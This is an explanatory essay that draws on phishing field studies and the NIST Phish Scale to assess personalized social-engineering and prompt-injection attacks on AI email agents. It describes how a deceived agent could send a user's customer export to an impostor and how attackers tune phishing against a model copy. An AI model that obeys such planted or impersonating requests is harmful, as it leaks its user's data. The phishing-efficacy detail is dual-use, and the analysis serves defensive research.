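# What targeted phishing research predicts about personalized attacks on AI agents that act for users

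## Phishing, pretexts and AI agents that act for one user

In phishing, someone sends a message posing as a person or organisation that the recipient has reason to trust, and tries to make the recipient click a link, reveal information or take another harmful action. Most of the official definitions in the *phishing* glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assume that the recipient is human, using terms such as "individuals", "users" and "subscriber". That assumption is weakening because people have begun to hand their inboxes to AI systems. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology commentator M.G. Siegler describes AI agents as starting to take over email and other trivial tasks. According to *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026), Google's new Gemini agent carries out multi-step work across Google Workspace, Slack and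 Microsoft 365 without constant user input, though so far only enterprise customers in a private preview can use it.

Suppose a manager at a mid-sized company is moving the customer records to a new system, and the supplier's press release names both the project and the manager. An email assistant handles the manager's inbox and has access to the company's files and permission to answer routine requests. One evening an email arrives from a free webmail account, signed with a colleague's name. The sender mentions the project, says the company login is not working from home, and asks for this week's customer export to finish a slide deck. The email contains no link, attachment or hidden text. The assistant can find and send the export within seconds. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes similar simulations that Varonis, a data-security company, ran against an agent it had built for the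 purpose.

The email is spear phishing, which is phishing written for one recipient or a small group using facts about them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes generic phishing as a single message broadcast to many recipients. The story about the failed login is the pretext, the false reason the sender gives the recipient for complying. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) uses "pretexting" to mean impersonating a legitimate identity to obtain confidential information. Impersonation and a false story usually go together, but an attacker can also tell a false story under their real name.

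Context-matching means fitting a message to what the recipient is doing or expecting, whether or not the message contains personal details. A notice about a delayed parcel fits anyone who is waiting for one, and the sender doesn't need to know their name. Good spear phishing often uses both context and personal details, which makes them hard to separate in an experiment. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) wrote phishing emails at four cumulative levels of detail: the workplace, then the recipient's name and job title, then job responsibilities, then coworkers and a shared project. A shared project is a personal detail, as a job title is, but if work on it is under way, it also matches what the recipient expects to hear about.

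The assistant in the example is a delegated agent, an AI system that reads content and takes actions for a specific user, with that user's data and permissions. Unlike a spam filter, which only sorts incoming mail, it can do what a sender asks. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark for email agents, therefore separately scores whether the agent disposes of a phishing email safely, for instance by reporting or archiving it, and whether it does what the sender wants. An agent that misses the deception can still send a harmless reply and cause no loss.

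### How a delegated agent handles a message

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into six components. An agent that handles email relies mainly on four of them: a language model, a planning module that turns a goal into a series of steps, a memory that carries information between interactions, and tools, which are programs the model can call to search files, open web pages or send mail.

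The assistant's developer writes a general instruction, and the user adds a task or a standing order, such as dealing with routine requests. When an email arrives, the assistant's software places it in the model's input next to those instructions. In Tan and colleagues' set-up, the model receives the sender, the subject, the body and any links. The model processes the instructions and the email as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

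The model then writes out what to do next. Tan and colleagues offer it eight actions: report, archive, ignore, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information. Agents with more tools usually need several steps. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a browser and describes an observation–action loop. The model receives the user's task, the history so far and the current state of the page, and returns one browser action. That action changes the page, and the changed page becomes part of the next input. For the customer export, the agent might search the mailbox, look at the file, draft a reply and send it. Each result goes back into the model's input, and Chu notes that it typically carries no explicit mark of how far to trust it.

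The agent's actions run with the user's access. According to Microsoft's documentation on delegated permissions, an application acting for a user can reach only what its granted scopes cover and the user's own privileges allow. If the manager may open the customer export and the assistant's scopes include files, neither limit stops the assistant from opening it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* notes that the company often designs agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase. It also advises users against very broad instructions, such as reviewing all mail and taking whatever action seems necessary, because these make it easier for misleading content to influence the agent.

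The loop contains no check on the sender's right to ask unless a designer adds one. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, separates three questions that often arise together in one cooperative message: who is asking, what evidence supports the claim, and whether the user has permitted the action. Answering one does not answer the others. A technical check on the email in the example could correctly confirm that it came from the webmail account in its header. Even if the real colleague had written it, the company might still forbid sending customer data to a private address.

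Chu describes a related failure, principal trust inversion, in which an agent implicitly treats its environment, including every email from outside, as highly trustworthy. Most agents do this. They should give most weight to their developer, then to the operator (the business that deploys them), then to their user, and least to the environment. Email assistants are especially vulnerable because they tend to combine the three capabilities that Willison considers dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

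### Prompt injection and agent phishing

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening tool to approve it. This resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing input to the database in a form that it will never execute. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently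 confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority.

Agent phishing is a believable request sent to an agent through a normal channel by someone with no right to make it. In the example of the email about the customer export, the model can correctly read the email as a message from a third party rather than an order from its user. It can still send the file because it mistakes the sender for a colleague, and helping colleagues with such requests is part of its job. According to Varonis, defences against prompt injection focus on what the model parses from data, while defences against agent phishing focus on verifying who is asking before any sensitive action runs.

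He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, draw the line formally. Their benchmark concerns social engineering, the manipulation of a target through impersonation, exploited trust and psychological pressure. An attacker A holds a conversation with an agent π, which works for a user U in an environment E of simulated applications. The attacker has partial knowledge K of the user (K ⊆ U) and can reach the agent only through outside message channels. The rules forbid changing the agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, or planting text in the output of its tools. The conversation and its effects form a record ξ, and

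Success(ξ) = 1 if ξ contains a monetary loss or an information leak, and 0 otherwise.

Any loss must then come from tool calls that the agent makes under pressure from the conversation. An agent that believes the whole story but transfers and reveals nothing counts as safe. In a separate condition, He and colleagues test conversations with added prompt injection. Tan and colleagues also try to keep prompt injection separate, by excluding explicit instruction overrides and fabricated system directives from their emails. A second model judges whether their samples look realistic.

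Prompt injection and social engineering are harder to separate outside the laboratory. A request for credentials carries an implicit instruction, as Varonis concedes about some of its own scenarios. Attackers also combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and the company's general guidance classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering. In an example from Boots that fits both descriptions, one agent sends another a report that falsely claims the user approved an action and tells the recipient to proceed.

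The channel does not determine how to classify an attack either. *When Bots Take the Bait* studies deceptive content that attackers put into web forms, pop-ups and confirmation prompts, without sending the agent a message. Korgul and colleagues call their attacks prompt injections, yet build them from principles of human persuasion, such as authority and social proof, combined with known techniques for manipulating language models. It is more useful to ask which error an attack depends on. The attack may need the model to mistake content for a command, or to accept a false account of who is asking and why. Many attacks benefit from both errors.

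### Tailoring to the person, the task or the model

Tailoring an attack means changing it in any way to fit a particular person, task or model. Different kinds of tailoring require the attacker to know very different things.

Attackers can tailor a phishing message to a person by using facts about them. Czybik and colleagues automated this, starting with little more than a list of email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address and took the first five results. Language models running on local machines then picked out what concerned the person, condensed it into a profile, and wrote an email to match. When the target is an agent acting for a user, the facts are about the user. A study by He and colleagues varies how much the attacker knows, from minimal identity information up to transaction history and medical records. But at the level where the attacker knows the most,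 the agent also loses its means of checking the story with someone else, so comparing the levels cannot isolate the effect of personal facts.

An attacker can tailor an attack to an agent's current task without any personal facts about the user. Korgul and colleagues do this kind of context-matching by making the planted text refer to whatever the user has asked the agent to do. If the task is to summarise a calendar entry, the generic version promises access to "the content", while the tailored version promises access to the event's details.

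Tailoring to the model exploits the habits of one AI system. Tan and colleagues do this through feedback. One model proposes a small edit to a set of instructions for writing phishing emails, another writes a batch, and the target agent processes the batch. The edit is kept only if the agent's score gets worse. Half of that score depends on whether the agent disposes of the phishing emails safely, three tenths on whether it complies with the harmful request, and the rest on how well it tells phishing from ordinary mail. The procedure therefore gives more weight to getting past the agent unnoticed than to getting it to comply.

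That last kind has no close counterpart in attacks on people. A phisher who tested forty drafts on one employee would alert the employee long before the fortieth, but an attacker can test a copy of a model in private as often as the budget allows. Studies of people vary personal facts and sometimes the fit with the recipient's situation, while agent experiments often vary the task or the model. Figures for "the effect of tailoring" from a university's phishing exercise and an agent benchmark may therefore measure different things.

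### The inference from people to agents

The case for expecting tailored attacks on agents is short. Tailoring raises the success of an attack, automation makes tailoring cheap, and so attackers should bring tailored attacks to agents as well. A little notation shows where each claim enters. Let p₁ be the chance that a generic attack succeeds, p₂ the chance that a tailored one does, V the value of a success to the attacker, and c the extra cost of tailoring one attack. Tailoring pays when

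(p₂ − p₁) × V > c.

The claim about success concerns the difference p₂ − p₁. Applying it to agents assumes that they respond to familiar details roughly as people do. *When Bots Take the Bait* takes this view, holding that agents inherit the blind spots that social engineers exploit in humans. Boots warns that a disguise that works on a human user may not have the same effect on an AI recipient. Boots's position is the safer starting point because it leaves the size of the effect to experiment. Even among people, the difference could be positive or negative. Francia and colleagues point out that workplace details can make a message more or less credible, and an outdated job title or a project that ended last spring gives the recipient a reason to doubt it.

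The claim about automation concerns c. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about three cents per email, but that figure covers personalisation with facts from public web pages. An attacker who tailors an attack to the task also has to know or guess what the agent is doing, and one who tailors it to the model needs access to that model or to one with similar weaknesses. The argument depends on this knowledge being cheap too. It also depends on attackers having been held back by the labour of research and writing, rather than by the work of turning a stolen file or password into money.

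The conclusion holds only if V is large enough, which means that the agent can access something worth stealing and no confirmation step blocks the theft. It also requires that defenders adapt no faster than attackers, and that p₁ is low enough for tailoring to improve on it. If a plain request with no personal facts already gets most assistants to hand over the customer export, tailoring adds little, and attackers have no reason to look up the project's name. Agents could then be easy targets without tailored attacks ever becoming common.

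## How much personalization raises click rates among people

To measure p₂ − p₁ for people, researchers have to send tailored and generic emails to comparable recipients and count the clicks. Much of the early work on automated spear phishing did not do this. In 2023, for instance, one researcher generated emails for more than 600 members of the UK Parliament but never sent them. Czybik and colleagues ran the largest field experiment on automated personalization so far, sending emails to staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany.

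### The Braunschweig experiment

The 7,741 recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The experiment was part of the university's existing compulsory phishing training, so nobody could opt out. A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a briefing that announced the exercise without giving exact dates. It linked to material on spotting phishing and told them to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The phishing emails arrived during working hours over two weeks. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the training.

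The spam filter had whitelisted the sending server, so it let the emails through, and the click rates measure only how people responded to them. The whitelisting may have made little difference, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested their attacks against it. They note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its recurring sender names, but an attacker can change those.

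An attacker can only personalize an email to someone who has information online. A web search found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses. The researchers randomly chose 100 of these people to receive human-written spear phishing. They sorted the rest into three groups by the length of the profile their software had produced, and randomly picked 200 people from each group to receive generic phishing instead. That left 3,310 people for automated spear phishing. The 3,731 employees for whom the search found nothing all received generic phishing.

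The automated emails came from the sequence of web search, profile and email described earlier. Between the profile and the email, a language model picked whichever of twelve invented senders seemed most likely to appeal to the recipient. The senders' web domains suggested academic collaborations, conferences, training courses, university programmes or international exchanges. Another model, which the researchers had trained further on made-up examples, then wrote an email around a single link. It also chose the topic, usually something like a conference invitation, a proposed collaboration or a seminar. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four for inappropriate content.

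A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 human-made emails, spending five minutes on each person's web pages and two minutes on the text. These emails used the same invented senders. The generic phishing emails used two templates. One, written by hand, told staff to change their password for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other, which invited staff to fill in a short survey about internal communications.

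Click rates were 10.0% for automated spear phishing, 24.2% for human-written spear phishing and 3.9% for generic phishing. The two generic emails had similar rates, 3.7% for the survey and 4.1% for the password request.

### Does personalization triple the click rate?

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate, and their abstract on the USENIX Security 2026 website uses the same phrase. The January 2026 preprint gives a factor of 2.74. Two of the researchers work at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose news page *AI Goes Phishing* has "three times as effective" under its headline but a factor of 2.4 in its text.

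The preprint's counts explain most of the disagreement. The click rate for all spear phishing was 10.8%, and dividing that by 3.9% gives 2.74. This ratio is a poor measure of automated personalization because it includes the human-written emails. The factor of 2.4 matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the password email alone, although BIFOLD does not explain its calculation. The 10.0% is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent, while the other headline rates are based on emails delivered. Mail servers accepted 3,177 of the automated emails, so the click rate for delivered emails was 10.4%.

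Correcting the denominator slightly increases the apparent effect, but a more serious problem inflates it. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public profiles, while every tailored email went to someone with one. People with profiles clicked more often even when both groups received the same generic emails, at 32 of 547 (5.9%) compared with 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) for people without profiles. Some of this difference may come from abandoned mailboxes, since 17% of the generic emails to people without profiles never arrived, compared with 9% of those to people with profiles.

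The sounder comparison leaves out everyone without a profile. Within each profile group, chance decided who received a tailored email and who received a generic one, so the recipients should be alike in other respects. The ratio is then

(330 / 3,177) ÷ (32 / 547) = 10.4% ÷ 5.9% ≈ 1.8.

In this comparison, personalization nearly doubled the click rate. The estimate is imprecise because the generic emails received only 32 clicks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.25 to 2.5, which establishes a real increase and makes a tripling unlikely. Dividing clicks by emails sent for both kinds of email gives a ratio of 1.9, so the choice of denominator hardly matters once the recipients are comparable.

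Earlier training exercises at the same university suggest a similar figure. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff clicked on a fake Outlook password reset, and 7.0% of non-academic staff clicked on a similar email about the conferencing service Webex. The 10.4% click rate for tailored emails is about 1.5 to 2 times as high. This comparison is rough because staff may have learned from the earlier exercises.

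BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the participants had received a warning and security training and the researchers used simple models. The warning probably lowered the click rates, but it may not have lowered the multiplier. The password email closely resembled the ones in earlier training, so staff who had just read a briefing on spotting phishing may have recognised it more easily than an invitation to a conference in their own field. If so, the briefing reduced generic clicks more than tailored ones, and the multiplier among unprepared staff would be smaller than 1.8. The experiment had no group without a briefing, so it cannot show how the briefing affected the multiplier.

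### Personal facts and topics changed together

Besides including personal facts, the tailored emails typically offered something an academic might want, such as a place at a conference, while the generic emails asked for a password change or two minutes of the reader's time. An academic might click on a conference invitation because conferences are part of the job, whether or not the email mentions their research.

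The multiplier depends on which generic email is used for comparison. Among people with profiles, 6.8% clicked on the survey and 4.9% on the password request, so the tailored emails were clicked 1.5 times as often as the survey and 2.1 times as often as the password request. The two generic rates are based on 18 and 14 clicks, so the difference between the topics could be chance. To isolate the effect of the personal facts, the researchers would have needed a fifth condition in which people received the same kinds of invitation from the same senders without the personal details.

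The comparison between human-written and automated spear phishing comes closer to holding the topic constant. Both kinds of email used the same senders and the same kind of public information, and Czybik and colleagues describe their topics as similar. Yet recipients clicked on 24 of the 99 delivered human-written emails, more than twice the automated rate. How well a writer selects and uses the facts therefore seems to matter a great deal. A single expert wrote all the human emails, though, and the sample is small enough that their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

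### More information did not bring more clicks

In Braunschweig, the people with the most public information were the hardest to fool with automated spear phishing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if personal facts made phishing persuasive. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails and combines the two generic templates.

| Recipients | Automated spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
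|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest profiles | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium profiles | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Richest profiles | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All with profiles | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

For people with the richest profiles, tailoring raised the click rate by less than one percentage point. The ratio in that row is very uncertain because there were only ten generic clicks, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a doubling. The drop in the tailored click rate, from about 12% to 6%, is based on much larger numbers and is unlikely to be due to chance.

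Czybik and colleagues attribute this result to how their models handled long inputs. Given little material, a model repeated the few facts it had in a short, concrete email, but given a lot, it paraphrased, dropped details and drifted towards other themes. The researchers support this explanation with three measures of shared vocabulary. The first is the similarity between the text from the web and the resulting profile, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 60th percentile, it fell from 0.4 for the shortest profiles to 0.28 for the medium ones and 0.2 for the richest. The second is the share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email, which had a median of 0.17 for the richest profiles and 0.18 for the others. The third is the overlap between the 15 most frequent words in the profile and in the email, which was minimal for 70% of emails based on the richest profiles, 65% for the shortest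 and 62% for the medium ones.

This evidence is only suggestive. A difference between 0.17 and 0.18 is too small to explain why the click rate halved, and an email of ordinary length will always repeat a smaller share of a long profile than of a short one. The first measure shows a larger change, but much of it falls between the short and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changed. The measures also count words, so they can miss a good paraphrase, which can be as personal as a copied phrase.

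The recipients may be another explanation. University staff with long public profiles may include many established academics, who often receive unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations. They could have learned to ignore such invitations, which the software tended to write. Czybik and colleagues consider whether these people are more aware of phishing or use email differently. People with the richest profiles clicked on generic emails as often as those with the shortest, so there is no sign that they are more cautious overall. They may still be especially wary of academic invitations.

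Francia and colleagues asked 180 US workers what they would do with simulated phishing emails personalized at four levels of detail. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level, which covered only the workplace, to 43.0% at the highest. It was about 36% at both middle levels. The participants knew that every email was fake, and their survey answers may differ from what they would do in a busy inbox.

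The two studies differ importantly in where their facts came from. Workers in the survey typed in their own job descriptions and projects, so the model started with accurate, relevant information. The Braunschweig software had to find facts on web pages and select the relevant ones. Some of the survey emails still contained errors. One participant rejected an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job. An attacker with stolen company files would have information closer in quality to the survey's, and might gain more from additional detail than one who relies on a web search.

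### Smaller trials with larger effects

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They were randomly assigned to four groups of about 25. For two groups, software researched each person online and wrote them a personal email, and in one of these groups the researchers could correct the results before sending. The third group received an email written by human experts, and the control group received a version of an ordinary spam email.

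Click rates were 54% for the fully automated emails, 56% for the automated emails with human corrections, 54% for the experts' email and 12% for the control. The rate for the fully automated emails was 4.7 times the control's, but the control's 12% represents three clicks, so the confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14.

The control email also made the gap look larger than it would be against competent generic phishing. The researchers started with spam from their own inboxes and softened its suspicious wording until every email program they tested let it through. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the email mentioned a research seminar, which connected it slightly to the recipients. The other groups received emails that humans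 or software had designed around established principles of persuasion. The factor of 4.7 therefore combines the effects of personalization, better writing and a more attractive offer.

The experts' email makes a better baseline. Everyone in the group got the same message, apart from the recipient's name, offering a place in a cross-disciplinary research project at a well-known university. The experts needed to know only that the recipients were students or researchers, yet their email did as well as those that drew on each person's own work. However, a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 copies and, surprisingly, 72% of those recipients clicked. This implies about five clicks on the other 13 copies, or 38%. The click rate for individually researched emails was therefore about the same as for the experts' email if the faulty copies count, and about 1.4 times as high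 if they don't. The groups are too small to distinguish even the larger figure reliably from no effect.

In the follow-up questions, about 40% of the responses in both automated groups mentioned personalization as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the control. Personalization may have replaced other reasons for clicking without adding many clicks. The click rates above 50% should not be applied to ordinary workplaces, because the participants had signed up to receive emails that matched their interests, and several wrote that they were looking for just such an opportunity.

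*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, reports a still larger ratio. Maroni built a system that started with only an email address, looked for the owner's social media accounts and wrote a message about one of their apparent interests. Eight of 28 recipients clicked, compared with one of 28 who were sent a generic email based on real phishing. The confidence interval for this eightfold difference runs from roughly 1 to 60, and the comparison was not randomised. The first group were volunteers from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning, who had agreed to the use of their data and knew that a message might come. The second group were engineering students from a list supplied by the IT department, and they received their emails about three weeks later.

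The thesis's results within the tailored group are more useful. None of the five people addressed by the wrong name clicked, and two of the three people who replied to Maroni's tailored emails did so to point out mistakes. When the topic matched an interest visible on the recipient's social media, 7 of 14 people clicked, compared with 1 of 14 when it did not. The people with matching topics may differ in other ways, since they had left more for the system to find. But the pattern agrees with the Braunschweig results and the survey by Francia and colleagues, where personalization helped to the extent that it was correct and relevant.

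Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* describes a randomised trial in a company, planned with the professional services firm KPMG, of emails personalized by job title, department and office location. According to the abstract of the resulting master's thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, AI-personalized phishing produced significantly more clicks than generic emails, but the abstract gives no click rates. The generic figures came from a historical benchmark, so differences between campaigns may explain part of the gain. Results did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

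### A range for the multiplier

The evidence suggests that automated personalization with public facts multiplies click rates by about 1.3 to 2.5. The best single estimate is 1.8, from the only large comparison that randomly assigned tailored emails among several thousand similar people. The range reflects the uncertainty in that estimate and the different results for the two generic emails. Francia and colleagues found a 1.3-fold increase in their survey, but they measured the effect of adding detail to emails that already named the recipient's workplace. Factors of 4.7 and 8 are far above this range, but they come from a handful of control clicks and from generic emails that make poor baselines.

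The multiplier may fall to about 1 when the generic email already suits its audience well, as the experts' email did. It may also rise as models improve. Czybik and colleagues ran small models of at most 14 billion parameters on their own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief trial. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable. In Braunschweig, people with profiles clicked on human-written emails at about four times the rate for generic phishing, which indicates what better use of the same information could achieve. Heiding and colleagues' automated emails matched those of human experts, though under easier conditions. A forecast should therefore allow for a multiplier of up to four, although no one has yet measured one that high for automated emails against a sound baseline.

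The number of clicks a multiplier adds also depends on the starting rate. In Braunschweig, a 1.8-fold increase added 4.5 clicks per hundred delivered emails. In the survey, a 1.3-fold increase added 11 people per hundred who said they would click, because so many were willing to click at the lowest level of detail. A target that already falls for 60% of generic attacks cannot become 1.8 times as vulnerable, because the rate would exceed 100%. The attacker's calculation depends on p₂ − p₁, so the relevant measure is the difference in percentage points.

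### From clicks to losses

None of these click rates measures harm. The links in Braunschweig led to a training page, so no one could enter a password or open a dangerous file. Some people who click will recognise a fake login page, and others will give up a password that is useless without a second means of identification. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of how often a click earns the attacker money, so their economic model used the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers.

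Losses may not rise by the same factor as clicks, because tailoring may also change the share of clicks that lead to loss. In the company trial, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* also counted how many recipients completed the action that the email asked for. Emails tailored to the organisation did better on this measure than emails tailored to the individual. The abstract suggests that very personal emails sometimes arouse mistrust. An attacker who judged emails by clicks alone could therefore choose a kind that leads fewer people to complete the action.

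Tailoring may also make people who do not click less likely to report the email. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 37% of those who would not open the link said they would report the email when it contained the least detail, and 28% when it contained the most. The share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Reports let a security team warn others and block the sender, so a campaign that draws fewer reports could last longer and do more damage than its click rate suggests.

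How much the extra clicks are worth also depends on how many people can give the attacker what they want. Czybik and colleagues point out that one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation's systems. If each of n recipients clicks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the Braunschweig click rates for people with profiles, a generic phishing email sent to 50 people has a 95% chance of getting at least one click, and tailoring raises that to more than 99%. With ten recipients, tailoring raises the chance from 45% to 67%. The full factor of 1.8 applies only when the attacker needs one particular person to click, such as the manager with access to the customer records.

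## Why messages that fit the recipient's situation succeed

People in Braunschweig clicked more often on tailored emails, but those emails differed from the generic ones in several ways at once. Personalized emails usually combine five features, and the email about the customer export has four of them. It contains personal facts, such as the name of the manager's project. It also seems to come from someone the manager knows, asks for something that is part of the manager's job, and arrives during the move to the new system. The attacker could add the fifth feature, pressure, by claiming that a director is waiting for the slides or that the meeting starts in an hour.

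An attacker can use each ingredient without the others. A notice about a new holiday policy concerns every employee but contains no personal facts. An email that gets someone's name, job title and home town right may still ask for something that person never does. Some ingredients require research on each target, while others need only a good guess about the organisation, so how much research an attacker needs depends on which ingredients produce the clicks.

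### A familiar sender

The clearest evidence on the effect of the apparent sender comes from a 2005 experiment at Indiana University. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected lists of friends from social networking sites and matched them against the university's address book. They sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same email from an invented person with a university address. *Phishing Studies* (Schneier on Security, 2007) describes the message as a few casual words and a link. It contained no facts about the recipient and gave no reason to log in.

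The link led to a page outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid password. They checked passwords through the university's login service without storing them. According to a blog post, Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007), 349 of 487 students (72%) fell for the message from a friend and 15 of 94 (16%) fell for the one from a stranger. Using a friend's name made the attack about 4.5 times as successful (95% confidence interval roughly 2.8 to 7.2).

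Because of a programming error, a third group of students received an email that addressed them by someone else's name and appeared to have originated with them. They were supposed to receive a message that a friend was passing on from a wider circle of friends. Despite these mistakes, 139 of the 260 students (53%) entered their passwords.

These rates are probably too high for today's workplaces. The researchers chose students who had revealed a lot about themselves online. Many participants also did not know how easily a stranger could forge a sender's address, and insisted afterwards that the researchers must have broken into their accounts. Forgery has since become harder. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, list several ways a mail server can check whether a message comes from infrastructure the sender's organisation has authorised. An attacker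 can still put a colleague's name on a webmail account despite these checks.

A phishing email can succeed even if the sender is not a friend or does not exist. Jagatic and colleagues cite a study of 400 West Point cadets in which 80% followed a link about their grade report in an email from a fictitious colonel. The email combined authority with a topic that concerns every cadet, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

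### Rating how well a message fits

NIST's Phish Scale rates how hard an email is for people to recognise as phishing. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) proposed it in *A Phish Scale* because organisations were misreading the results of their training exercises. A low click rate may mean that staff have learned to spot phishing, or only that the email was easy to spot.

The scale builds on earlier NIST exercises, which suggested that recipients noticed an email's persuasive features and discounted its suspicious ones when its premise matched their work, but noticed the suspicious features when it did not. For example, an accounts clerk looking for a missing invoice might open an attachment with the wrong file type, while the same attachment might put off a chemist who never handles invoices.

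The first part of the rating is a count of cues, the features that might reveal that the email is phishing. There are 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, links that hide their true address, generic greetings and threats. Up to 8 cues count as "few", 9 to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

The second part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits its recipients. Under the method that Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) set out in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, someone who knows the recipients' work gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

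1. The email imitates a workplace process.
2. It is relevant to the recipients' work.
3. It fits other current events, inside or outside the workplace.
4. It makes recipients worry about what will happen if they don't click.
5. Recipients have had training or warnings that would help them recognise it.

The last element makes phishing easier to detect, so the rater subtracts it:

Alignment = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ − E₅.

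The score can range from −8 to 32. A score of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

One of the exercises that Steves and colleagues describe shows how this works. An invented colleague emailed 73 people in a NIST unit that handled finances and administration, attaching an unpaid invoice and asking for payment. The 2019 version of the scale had no numerical scores for alignment, but a rater using the later guide might reason as follows. Invoices often arrive by email (6). Paying them was central to the work of about a third of the unit, and the sender had a NIST address (6). A real unpaid invoice had recently put the whole unit on alert for others (8). Ignoring the email might lead to a late payment, which is a moderate worry (4). Staff had received general phishing training, though nothing so specific (4). The alignment score is then

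6 + 6 + 8 + 4 − 4 = 20,

which is strong. The email contained eight cues, so it falls into the "few" category. The guide rates an email with few cues and strong alignment as "very difficult" to detect. Of the 73 recipients, 15 (20.5%) fell for it.

Another rater might give the training 8 points instead of 4, which would lower the alignment to 16, or medium. The final rating would stay the same, because a message with few cues and medium alignment is also rated "very difficult". This tolerance is useful because raters have to rely on judgement.

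The table shows all seven exercises. The published click counts for the two most successful exercises do not match their group sizes, so both rows give the same range.

| Premise | Recipients | Cues | Alignment | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule, apparently from NIST's director | 64 | 7 | High | 44–49% |
| Warning about visits to forbidden websites | 73 | 14 | High | 44–49% |
| Unpaid invoice | 73 | 8 | High | 20.5% |
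| New voicemail | 69 | 11 | Medium | 11.6% |
| Valentine's e-card | 4,977 | 13 | Low | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 66 | 18 | Medium | 9.1% |
| Check for a compromised security token | 5,024 | 12 | Medium | 8.7% |

Alignment predicts these click rates better than the number of cues does. The website warning contained more cues than the voicemail notice, yet people in the same unit clicked on it about four times as often. But it also threatened disciplinary action, so fear may account for some of the clicks. People clicked on the e-card slightly more often than the token check despite its lower alignment, perhaps because they are curious about secret admirers. Steves and colleagues set the boundaries between few, some and many cues after looking at these click rates, so the exercises are not an independent test of the scale.

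Rozema and Davis tested this by sending 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company one email each, chosen at random from 19 templates that security staff had rated. Click rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. These results support the scale as a whole, but they don't show how much alignment contributes, because the hard emails had both fewer cues and higher alignment.

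A larger study suggests that an email's premise can matter far more than personal facts. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten phishing emails that a large US healthcare organisation sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the rate at 1.8% for an Outlook password reset, 27.65% for a message about the dress code and 30.8% for one about the holiday policy.

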